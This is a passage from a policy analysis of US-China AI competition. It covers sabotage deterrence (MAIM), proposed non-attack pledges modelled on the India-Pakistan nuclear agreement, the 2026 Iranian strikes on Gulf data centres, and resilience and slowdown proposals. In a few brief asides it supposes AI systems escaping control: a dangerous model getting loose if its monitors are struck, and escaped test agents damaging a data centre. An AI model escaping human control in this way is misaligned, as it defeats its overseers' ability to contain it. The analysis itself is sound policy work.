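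In four cases out of ten, China would be attacking a project that was not a bid for dominance. Washington would then have little reason to show restraint again, since restraint had not protected it. Beijing could first ask about the run over the incident channel, but a denial from Washington would prove little.

The escalation ladder is least useful when a training run will finish soon. Each step takes time, because the saboteur has to judge the damage and the victim has to decide whether to give in. If each of four steps took three weeks, the ladder would take twelve. If the run would finish in eight, China would have to start near the middle or skip the last step. If it started near the middle, Washington would face a serious attack without the earlier warnings that should have explained it.

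### When one side is close to winning

Whether MAIM steadies a race depends partly on what it is compared with. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with a secret, heavily protected race in which frightened governments attack each other without warning. A shared escalation ladder and agreed red lines would probably improve on that, and governments can discuss both without endorsing sabotage.

The threat itself probably works best early, before a government has spent much on a bid for dominance. If C in the earlier model falls from 10 to 2 because the project is nearly complete and most of the money is spent, sabotage that does no further harm has to work 98 percent of the time to make stopping worthwhile. A leader in that position has more to gain from finishing quickly, or from disabling the rival's means of attack, than from giving up. Mueller's first strategy includes such attacks, and he warns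 that they could trigger a major war.

The state threatening sabotage also has reason to act early. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but warns that better surveillance and cyber defence could make covert sabotage impossible. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would then rest on missile threats alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A Chinese government that expected this might use covert sabotage while it still worked.

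A state also cannot easily prove that it is able to hack a rival's systems. It can show off a missile without losing it, but if it reveals a way into a rival's network, the rival can close it. So cyberattacks, the most controllable kind of sabotage, are also the hardest to threaten convincingly. Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger, that one side may enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems are already compromised. Delaney thinks sabotage would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun over Taiwan. American leaders might then discover the threat to their AI projects only after a war over something else had started.

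## Pledges not to attack AI infrastructure

A non-attack pledge is a promise to leave certain targets alone. It is the opposite of MAIM, under which governments would leave their AI projects open to sabotage and expect it if they bid for dominance. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites. No government is known to have made such a pledge about AI.

### Proposals so far

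Mazarr comes closest to proposing such a pledge. He suggests that the United States and China make "formal commitments not to preempt the other's AI progress", and that the United States write its promise into official doctrine. He doesn't list the sites or acts that the promise would cover. He thinks it would not be enough alone because the two countries trust each other too little, but he sees it as a base for other measures.

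In 2017 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in which governments would promise not to aim cyberattacks at technology companies or critical infrastructure, but they never negotiated it.

Published accounts of the Trump-Xi summits in September and November 2026 do not mention a pledge not to attack AI sites. Before the September meeting, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported some hope for an agreement to stop AI systems from damaging critical infrastructure. Such an agreement would not protect AI infrastructure itself from attack.

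By contrast, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run an exercise to work out under what conditions, and how, it might block a Chinese AGI project. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described the report as suggesting strikes, though the report's summary does not recommend them. A Chinese official who saw only that entry would have reason to fear an attack.

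*Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends that the US government declare it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. It would leave the list of companies vague, to protect more of them and keep Washington's options open. A pledge not to attack needs a precise list because each side has to know what to avoid, though vagueness can suit a threat.

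### Targets and acts

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists possible targets, including laboratories, chip plants, power lines, the models themselves, and the people who build or fund them.

| Target | What an attack could achieve | Difficulty for a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Stop training for months | Many also serve hospitals, banks and armed forces |
| Chip plants | Cut off new chips for years | The most important ones are in Taiwan |
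| Power supply | Stop a data centre without touching it | The same lines may feed a city or a military base |
| Model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) | Close the gap by copying them, or ruin the model by changing them | Outsiders cannot see the damage |
| Staff | Slow research and frighten others away | A killer can hide who sent him |

Chip plants would be hard to cover in such a pledge. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would be very unlikely to sign a text that treated those factories as foreign property. The factories could also be at risk from Taiwan itself. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested in a US Army journal that Taiwan should threaten to destroy them if China invaded.

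A missile strike is the easiest act to forbid because everyone can see it. Assassination is easy to define but harder to prove. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, notes that Iran blames Israel for killing five of its nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020.

A pledge probably has to leave out theft, because governments are unwilling to give up spying. They came closest in September 2015, when Xi and President Barack Obama promised not to steal trade secrets to help their own companies. Chinese commercial hacking seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials said China had broken the promise. Leaving out theft might make a pledge on sabotage easier to keep, since a country that can copy its rival's models has less reason to destroy them.

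Cyberattacks are the hardest attacks to define. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that governments disagree about which cyber operations count as an "attack" in the law of war, and about whether the law protects data as an object. A narrow reading of "attack" covers only operations that cause physical damage or injury, while a broader one also covers those that stop a system from working.

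If an intruder altered a small part of a company's training data, a model that took four months to train could turn out worse than the previous one. Under a narrow reading of the legal term "attack", this would not count, because nothing has broken. A pledge that used the term could therefore permit the kind of sabotage that is most likely in an AI race. A pledge against any interference that stops, slows or corrupts a system would be safer.

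The Chinese government might also ask why the pledge should forbid sabotage but allow the United States to cut off China's supply of chips, since that slows Chinese AI more than any reported hacking has.

### The Gulf strikes of 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented time anyone deliberately targeted commercial data centres in a military operation.

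Amazon divides its data centres in each region into at least three separate zones, so that if one fails, the others can take over. Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Several large banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

At the time, AP described the disruption as localised and limited. But the sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Two days later, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that customers in both countries had permanently lost data.

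Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, found no public evidence that any armed force was using the three sites, and noted that the United States generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data in the country.

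According to Georgia Tech, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also hit a data centre of Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March. On 31 March Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets. The next day another drone reportedly struck an Amazon site in Bahrain, and Iranian state media then claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

These were ordinary data centres, and nobody seems to have struck them to win an AI race. Within two weeks, both sides in the war apparently came to see data centres as fair targets, which makes a pledge more useful but harder to agree on.

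### One building, many customers

Under the law of armed conflict, a building becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security explains that the building itself must be used for military work, or almost certain to be, and that a contract between its owner and an army is not enough. An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

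A data centre therefore qualifies as a military objective if it runs or updates military AI during a war, but not merely because it trained a military model before the war. According to the analysis, a speculative advantage does not count, which suggests that a government could not lawfully bomb a civilian training run just because it feared what the finished model might do.

Suppose a building holds 1,000 racks of servers, of which hospitals use 500, banks use 450, and an air force uses 50 to plan its missions. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel would regard the whole building as a military objective and would not count the loss of the 950 civilian racks against an attack. The Red Cross thinks an attacker must weigh that loss and look for a way to disable only the 50 military racks, perhaps with a cyber operation. But even the Red Cross view would allow an attack on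 the building if the military gain were large enough.

A pledge could be limited to data centres that do no military work. A data centre that serves hospitals would then lose its protection if the air force used 5 percent of its racks. The air force could also move its software to another data centre overnight, and outsiders would have no way to tell. If the pledge instead protected every large data centre, each army would have a reason to put its most valuable software in one.

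Governments could promise to keep military and civilian computing in separate buildings. *Clouds of war* raises the question of whether the law already requires this, since governments must take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians. Separation would make a pledge not to attack much clearer, but it would be expensive, and armed forces rely on commercial providers because nobody else can supply computing on the scale they need.

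Sites that train AI models are easier to identify than ordinary cloud sites. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, they need dense clusters of specialised chips, sometimes more than 100,000, while ordinary cloud sites run on more conventional equipment. A pledge could name the largest training sites in each country, but these are also the sites that a government afraid of losing the race would most want to destroy. It would have much less reason to start a war over ordinary cloud sites, where civilian and military servers are hard to separate.

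### India, Pakistan and the yearly lists

In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Pakistan soon received intelligence reports that India might do the same to its uranium enrichment plants. According to Mehmood, the head of Pakistan's nuclear programme warned his Indian counterpart at a meeting in Vienna in 1983 that Pakistan would answer such an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. They signed an agreement on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in January 1991.

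India and Pakistan each promise not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations, directly or indirectly. These include reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and stores with significant quantities of radioactive material, according to *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* by NTI, a nuclear security charity. Every 1 January, the two governments tell each other the latitude and longitude of their sites. They exchanged lists for the 35th consecutive time in 2026, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

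The agreement is two pages long and has no inspections or penalties. Pakistan wanted regular meetings about how to carry it out, but India suspected these would lead to inspections. Each side has doubted that the other's list was complete. India has repeatedly offered to protect civilian and economic targets as well, and Pakistan has refused. Mehmood thinks a wider agreement could collapse because it would upset the balance between reassurance and deterrence. Pakistan, the weaker of the two, presumably does not want to give up threats it may need. China might object to a broad AI pledge for the same reason.

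The agreement's hardest test came in May 2025. After terrorists killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended a treaty on sharing river water. Pakistan then threatened to respond with "full force across the complete spectrum of national power", quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. India launched air strikes, and the two countries attacked each other's military sites for four days.

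NTI's *Risky Business* reports that no nuclear facility came to harm and credits the agreement, which is probably too generous. Neither side had much to gain by bombing a reactor in a four-day war, and fallout could have drifted back across the border. Still, unlike the water treaty, the agreement survived the war, and the governments exchanged lists as usual the following January.

There may have been one accidental hit. Indian forces struck an airbase at Sargodha, about 10 kilometres from the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is widely thought to store nuclear material underground. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti denied rumours that India had bombed the hills. According to The Wire, he thanked a reporter for telling him that they housed nuclear installations and added, "We did not know about it." The International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation leak from any Pakistani facility (The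 Week, *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan*, 2025).

In August 2026 India's former defence chief, Anil Chauhan, gave a different explanation. India had sent loitering munitions to find radars near Sargodha. These drones can fly for about two hours, circling while they look for a target, and come down if they find none. One of them "must have come and hit one of those hills", he said, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor* (2026). He was guessing. The lists are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement covered the site.

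Pakistan waited 15 months for even this much of an explanation. In 2024 Mehmood had proposed a joint commission to handle questions about the agreement, and it could have taken up this question within days. The agreement also sets no minimum distance between military operations and a listed site. Chauhan said he approved another strike on Sargodha after Pakistan had asked for talks.

### Nuclear plants in wartime

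Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release dangerous forces and kill many civilians. A nuclear plant loses this protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. China has joined the protocol, but the United States has not.

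Article 56 binds both Russia and Ukraine, but in March 2022 Russian troops attacked and seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Mehmood thinks Russia meant to gain bargaining power by raising the risk of a radioactive release. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, the article did not apply, because the only nuclear facilities it covers are power stations and neither attacker had joined the protocol.

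Mehmood recounts that American leaders considered attacking the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s and the Chinese one in the 1960s, and that Soviet leaders also considered attacking China's. In each case they decided that a strike would achieve too little and might start a wider war, even though they had not promised to hold back. Nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, were attacked. So fear of a wider war probably protects American and Chinese AI sites more than any pledge would.

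The reasoning behind Article 56 also fits AI badly, because a strike on a data centre would not release a dangerous force such as floodwater or radiation. A possible exception is a laboratory struggling to contain a dangerous model. If a strike killed the people watching the model or cut off their monitoring, the model might escape. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes this less far-fetched, and both governments would have an interest in ruling out such an attack.

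### The UN norm and the intruders

In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including experts from the United States and China, agreed on voluntary rules for peacetime. One is that a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or that impair its services to the public. The General Assembly called on all states to follow these rules.

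Each government decides which of its infrastructure is critical. Britain, for example, added data centres in 2024. The rule would cover a data centre that serves hospitals if its government had designated it as critical. Whether the rule would cover a site that only trains models is less clear, because such a site does not yet provide a service to the public.

In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

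The UN norm forbids damage, and the intruders had apparently not damaged anything, so they may have broken many American laws without breaking the norm. An AI pledge with the same wording would allow each side to set up hidden access to the other's data centres and wait. Forbidding the access itself would be better in principle, but intelligence agencies use the same access for spying, and American agencies presumably have it in China too.

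The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests a global treaty to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. It expects governments to resist binding prohibitions, whose effect would depend on compliance anyway, and is more hopeful about duties to improve security. Such duties would also help AI companies, though they are closer to protection than to a pledge not to attack. DGAP (2023), a German foreign policy institute, drafted a fictional declaration on cyber interference that emphasizes space systems and nuclear command, where a victim might respond too early. Governments may find it easier to agree on a short list of such systems than on all critical infrastructure.

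### What makes a pledge hold

The Indian and Pakistani agreement has four advantages that an AI pledge would only partly share.

| Condition | Nuclear sites in South Asia | AI sites in the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Clear targets | A yearly list of coordinates | Possible for large training sites, hard for weights, staff and shared data centres |
| Visible breaches | Bomb damage, and radiation that neighbours can measure | Missile damage is obvious, but tampering may look like a software fault |
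| Shared interest | Fallout could harm the attacker's own people | Weak, apart from chip supply and dangerous models |
| Retaliation in kind | Each side has sites that the other can hit | The side that is behind may welcome the exchange |

A non-attack pledge protects only the sites a country lists, so the country has a reason to list its civilian sites honestly, though it would still leave out secret ones. Under most arms control agreements, by contrast, a country gains by leaving things off its declaration. Some critics feared that the lists exchanged by India and Pakistan would help with a surprise attack, but Mehmood found no dangerous increase in vulnerability. Listing large AI sites would add even less risk because, as Brookings points out, data centres are costly to conceal.

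A missile leaves wreckage, but a company may never learn that its training run was sabotaged, because runs often fail for ordinary reasons. The Paris Peace Forum's *Toward a Digital Ceasefire* (2026) reports a discussion in which experts called cyber operations deniable and often cheaper than conventional attacks. Governments may need private companies to identify the attacker, and a company that accuses a state risks economic or legal retaliation. The experts discussed an independent monitoring body that would receive companies' data. For AI, that body would need access to the laboratories' records, which raises the same objections as inspection.

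India has a reason to spare Pakistani reactors because the wind can carry fallout across the border, whereas damage to an American data centre would harm China mainly through trade. The strongest interest the United States and China share may be in protecting Taiwan's chip plants, since both would suffer if the plants stopped working.

Pakistan's threat to retaliate in kind against Mumbai was frightening because India had as much to lose as Pakistan did. In an AI race, a trailing country might accept damage to its own AI infrastructure in return for damaging the leader's. Mueller therefore concludes that the threat would have to go beyond the attacker's AI sector, which makes it harder to believe after a small attack.

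A simple model shows how visibility and time work together. Let g be what a government gains by secretly breaking the pledge once. If the victim identifies it, the pledge collapses, and the two countries sabotage each other every year until the race is over, which costs the government h a year. Let v be the chance that the victim identifies it, and w the chance, each year, that the race is still open a year later. Keeping the pledge is better if

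g < v × h × w / (1 − w)

Suppose g is 10 and h is 5. If w is 0.9, the race will probably last for years, and the pledge holds as long as v is above about 0.22. If w is 0.5, the right side cannot exceed 5, so the government breaks the pledge even if it is certain to be identified. Better detection can therefore support a pledge early in the race but not near the end.

### When one side expects to lose

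A government has the most to gain from breaking its pledge when it expects to lose decisively, which is also when its rival most needs the pledge to hold. This is the same commitment problem as in the earlier preventive-war model, where a declining state facing a large shift in power expected 0.30 from attacking and 0.10 from waiting. To deter that state, breaking the pledge would have to reduce its expected payoff from attacking by 0.20, a fifth of the total value in dispute. Bad publicity and angry trading partners are unlikely to matter that much to a government that has already accepted the risk of war with a nuclear power.

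The pledge could make a difference in closer cases. In the version of the model where the declining state was unsure whether its rival's project would succeed, it attacked if it put the chance of success above 26 percent. If breaking the pledge reduced the attacker's payoff by a further 0.05, that threshold would rise to 44 percent. A government that put the chance at 35 percent would then wait, but one that put it at 50 percent would still attack.

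The Soviet Union and Japan signed a neutrality pact in April 1941 and kept it for four years while each fought the other's allies. In August 1945, when Japan was close to defeat, the Soviet Union attacked it with months of the pact still to run. The stronger side broke its promise when the pact no longer served its interests. Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme found in a 2010 study that pairs of countries with non-aggression pacts were less likely to fight. But that is an average across many ordinary rivalries, and it may not apply to a race that leaders expect one side to win permanently.

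A pledge could also make an attack more tempting. Mehmood sees it as a benefit that India and Pakistan have been able to secure their nuclear sites with minimal defences. If American companies likewise relied on a pledge and left their training sites lightly defended, those sites would be easier for the Chinese government to attack if it decided to break the pledge.

Beijing might refuse to sign because the pledge would protect the front-runner's project more than China's. It could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to chips.

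### Accidents, third parties and Taiwan

These objections don't apply to attacks that neither government wants. A stray munition like the one that may have hit the Kirana Hills could land on a data centre, and AI agents that escape from a test could damage one. The agreement between India and Pakistan covers only actions "aimed at" causing damage, so its wording would not cover such accidents. An AI version could add a minimum distance for military operations and a duty to stop the damage and report it at once over the incident channel. India and Pakistan also wrote their agreement before cyberattacks were a serious threat, and Mehmood recommends a separate ban on them.

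A pledge between the US and China would not have bound Iran in March 2026. But if both had promised not to encourage attacks indirectly, neither could openly arm a group attacking the other's data centres without breaking the pledge. After an anonymous attack, each would have a little more reason to believe the other's denial, especially if the pledge had lasted for years. In the pre-emption model, q, the estimated chance of attack, would then rise less.

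A pledge would also create a modest but useful political obstacle to attacks. An official who proposed sabotage would have to argue for breaking a promise that the president or Xi had made in public, and allies that host data centres might object.

The best reason for a pledge is that a war over something else could spread to AI sites. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions. A government in that position may not believe it is about to lose the AI race, so it would have less to gain from the attack and more reason to keep the war limited. In 2025 India and Pakistan bombed each other's airbases but apparently did not target nuclear sites, and a pledge on AI could give American and Chinese commanders a similar limit.

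A pledge not to attack AI infrastructure would have to exclude data centres that serve the armed forces, because no commander would spare a building used to guide enemy missiles. It could protect named training sites that do no military work, including those in neutral countries. *Clouds of war* warns that an army may feel compelled to attack data centres far from the fighting if its enemy's software runs there. American companies already have data centres in the Gulf, and Chinese firms rent computing power abroad.

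Even this limited pledge would be hard to keep if racing pressure were high when the war began. A government that had been too cautious to attack its rival's training sites in peacetime might decide that it had much less to lose by attacking them once a war over Taiwan was under way.

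## Resilience, shared gains and an agreed slowdown

A government is most likely to break a promise not to attack when it expects to lose the race badly. Some measures therefore try to make losing less bad, less likely or less sudden. These measures reduce the pressure to race, whereas hotlines, pledges and threats of sabotage try to manage its effects.

The preventive-war model gives an idea of how much these measures would have to achieve. In the large-shift case, the declining state expected 0.30 from attacking and 0.10 from waiting, because after the shift it would have no guaranteed share of the stakes and its rival would have a 90% chance of winning a war. If the declining state were sure of keeping a share k after the shift, waiting would be worth 0.10 + 0.9k, which is better than attacking if k is above about 0.22.

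Resilience limits what the winner can do to the loser, which helps the loser keep that share and lowers p′, the rival's later chance of winning a war. Sharing the gains gives the loser its share directly. A slowdown may not change the eventual loss, but it delays it, which lowers δ, the weight given to everything after the shift.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his alternative to sabotage threats Resilient Equilibrium. It asks a government to do four things:

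- Promise formally not to pre-empt the rival's progress, and visibly hold back from using new AI capabilities to dominate others. The two countries could also work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- Learn as much as possible about AI projects abroad, including signs that someone has lost control of a system. Mazarr expects this to become more important than intelligence on a rival's armed forces.
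- Keep investing in AI and in its use across the economy, because a government that fell decisively behind might do something desperate.
- Make the whole country resilient. AI facilities need hiding, dispersal, defences and spare capacity. Society needs better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, plans for recovering from disasters, and practice at working when some systems are down.

Mazarr gives priority to resilience because he thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. He wants each country to keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike made possible by superintelligence.

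He expects gradual progress, in which no lead brings sudden dominance, so the dangers he foresees are separate emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, or a system that escapes control. Few of these would come from a great power, and bombing a rival's data centres would prevent none of them. This strongly supports his argument, because preparing for such emergencies would benefit a country even if war over AI never threatened.

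The investment part of the strategy is harder for both countries to accept at once. They can both avoid falling decisively behind only if they stay fairly close together, and Washington wants a clear lead. Frudd reports that the day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said, "We must stay ahead," and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". If Chinese leaders believed Trump, they would put p′ close to 1. American chip controls also make it harder for China to follow the advice that Mazarr gives the United States.

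### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear planning, a country that can "ride out" an attack does not need to fire its missiles at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry hard to cripple and to be able to quickly develop counters to any weapons a rival builds with AI's help. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race goes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or slow it.

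*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous and unverified review posted on a blog, describes proposals for a new agency to develop countermeasures and a national intelligence centre for AI. According to the review, the strategy also assumes that the benefits of AGI may spread slowly enough for followers to catch up. Mueller's own chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is consistent with that assumption. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to absorb it.

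The length of the lead matters a great deal. Suppose the winner's advantage eventually runs out and the balance returns to even. Let h be the share of the future's value that falls within the years of the lead. Waiting is then worth

0.10 + 0.9 × (1 − h) × 0.30 = 0.37 − 0.27h

This is more than 0.30 as long as h is below about 0.26. If a government values each year 5 percent less than the one before, it should wait out any lead of less than about six years. At 10 percent, the limit is a little under three years. A government that expects to catch up within two years therefore has no good reason to start a war, even if it expects to be helpless in the meantime.

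That calculation fails if the winner uses its years ahead to make its lead permanent. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) gives a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing leads. AI that does AI research could produce a self-reinforcing lead, and the anonymous reviewer argues that waiting out the transition would then only delay defeat. This is the most serious objection to both strategies, and nobody can settle it in advance.

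If Fearon is right that a country with well-hidden nuclear weapons is safe from conquest, the loser of the race keeps its territory and government however far behind it falls. Chinese leaders who valued those at more than 0.22 of the stakes would have reason to wait rather than attack. An American who wants to prevent a Chinese attack on AI projects should therefore want Chinese nuclear forces to be secure. American plans for a national missile shield work against this because they add to Chinese fears about the future, even if, as Fearon expects, the shield could be bypassed.

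Fearon says redundant communications and secure control systems should be a priority even with today's technology. He thinks the attacked side would have ways to counter AI-guided missiles aimed at its conventional forces, much as it would for its nuclear forces, but that it helps to have time to put them in place. That makes early work on resilience more valuable than a larger effort later.

Resilience on the leader's side, by contrast, lowers the chance that an attack today would succeed. In the large-shift case, that chance has to fall from 50 to 30 percent before waiting is as good as attacking. Getting there takes years, and if Beijing learned that the main American training sites would be out of its reach in three years, it would have a reason to attack before then. Adding protection gradually, with no announced completion date, would be less provocative, but a half-finished defence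 would still leave weak points that an attacker could target.

### Promises to share the gains

A winner could also offer the loser a share of its gains, such as money, access to its best models, or the medicines and technologies those models produced. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinarily high profits. Governments could make similar promises to each other.

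If the United States promised China 35 percent of the stakes after winning, Chinese leaders in the model would prefer waiting to attacking only if they saw at least a 63 percent chance of receiving it. That is a lot of confidence to place in a country that, for the reasons Patell and Guest give, would no longer have anything to fear from breaking its promise.

Even a close ally has lost out in this way. Britain merged much of its work on the atomic bomb into the American project during the Second World War. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that full cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. In August 1946, less than a year after Japan surrendered, Congress passed a law that stopped the exchange of nuclear secrets. Few if any members of Congress knew about the agreement.

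Guaranteed access can fail in the same way. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened nuclear export rules in 1978, and France had to take over the supply in the 1980s. Each government could say that the other had changed the terms first.

Mueller observes that rewards have credibility problems, as threats do. He writes that they work best when the benefits continue as long as the other side behaves well, and when neither side gains much by backing out. This is an argument for sharing during the race. If Washington stopped sharing when its chance of winning a war had risen only from 0.5 to 0.6, China could still expect 0.20 from fighting, so Washington would risk war. If it waited until its chance was 0.9, China would expect to lose more by fighting than by giving in. Sharing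 early therefore means the weaker side can still punish the stronger side for cheating.

Near the end of the race this protection disappears, and the weaker side can rely only on what it already holds. An American company could cut off online access to a model in a minute. Chips China had already received would keep working but would be out of date within a few years. Published model weights and trained people would be much harder to take back. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, kept what they had learned when the cooperation ended, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

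The most credible gifts are therefore the ones that make the rival stronger. They would also speed up the trailing country's progress, so an American who considers a Chinese victory as bad as a war would be right to refuse. The case for sharing is stronger for technologies that make people healthier or safer without helping an army much, though a government afraid for its survival might not care enough about them. Mueller suggests that a multinational AI project that excluded China might still reassure Beijing, if Beijing expected America's partners to restrain Washington.

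American policy is moving towards less sharing with China. On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen summit, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The State Department had said the initiative behind the declaration was not meant to isolate any country. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

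China seems reluctant to depend on the access that Washington does allow. TechRadar reports that Bessent said in November that Chinese firms were ordering few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. A government would behave this way if it expected Washington to withdraw access later. The free models that Chinese companies release are closer to irreversible sharing than anything Washington has offered Beijing.

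### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

The most prominent proposals to slow AI down came from people inside American companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted Washington's help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

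Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures on the frontier lab employees' open letter by 2 August. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Both companies endorsed the letter, the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* the day after it appeared. The signatories worried that the companies might be close to automating AI research, with unpredictable effects on the speed of progress.

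The Hugging Face break-in earlier that month had also shaken OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 September the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws went further. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they urged the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately and keep to it until safety research had overtaken the race for capability.

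Eight days later Amodei published an essay that called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers, and international cooperation. He wanted to keep AI development slow enough for safety work to catch up, but not to stop it. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. But NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that he also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China.

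Trump rejected the idea within days. In a call to Nvidia's chief executive on 14 September, he described fears about AI as a "hoax", said the United States must beat China, and suggested the critics might be helping Beijing, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. His tone softened slightly after he met Xi in November, but he still opposed global rules that would slow the technology. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if the rules destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (both quoted in Frudd).

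China rejected the calls on the same day in September as Trump did. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That accusation is partly fair, because an agreement to slow down while Washington tightened its chip controls would hurt China more than the United States.

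Chinese officials take some of the dangers seriously. Mint notes that the country's internet regulator had updated its safety framework, which stresses the need to watch for AI outgrowing human control. But Chinese experts want development to come first. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the remarks from the South China Morning Post.

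According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel, but not to a slowdown. Each government can now cite the other's refusal as a reason not to reconsider its own.

### When a slowdown lowers the pressure

A slowdown gives the trailing country more time before it loses, and in the model enough time removes its reason to attack. If a government values each year 5 percent less than the one before, the δ of 0.9 in the large-shift case means that the shift is about two years away. Waiting becomes better than attacking once the shift is at least seven years away, so an agreement would have to add about five years, far more than a pause between two AI models. Five years is enough only if the leading country concedes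 almost everything in dispute during the delay. If it conceded only half, the shift would have to be about 18 years away.

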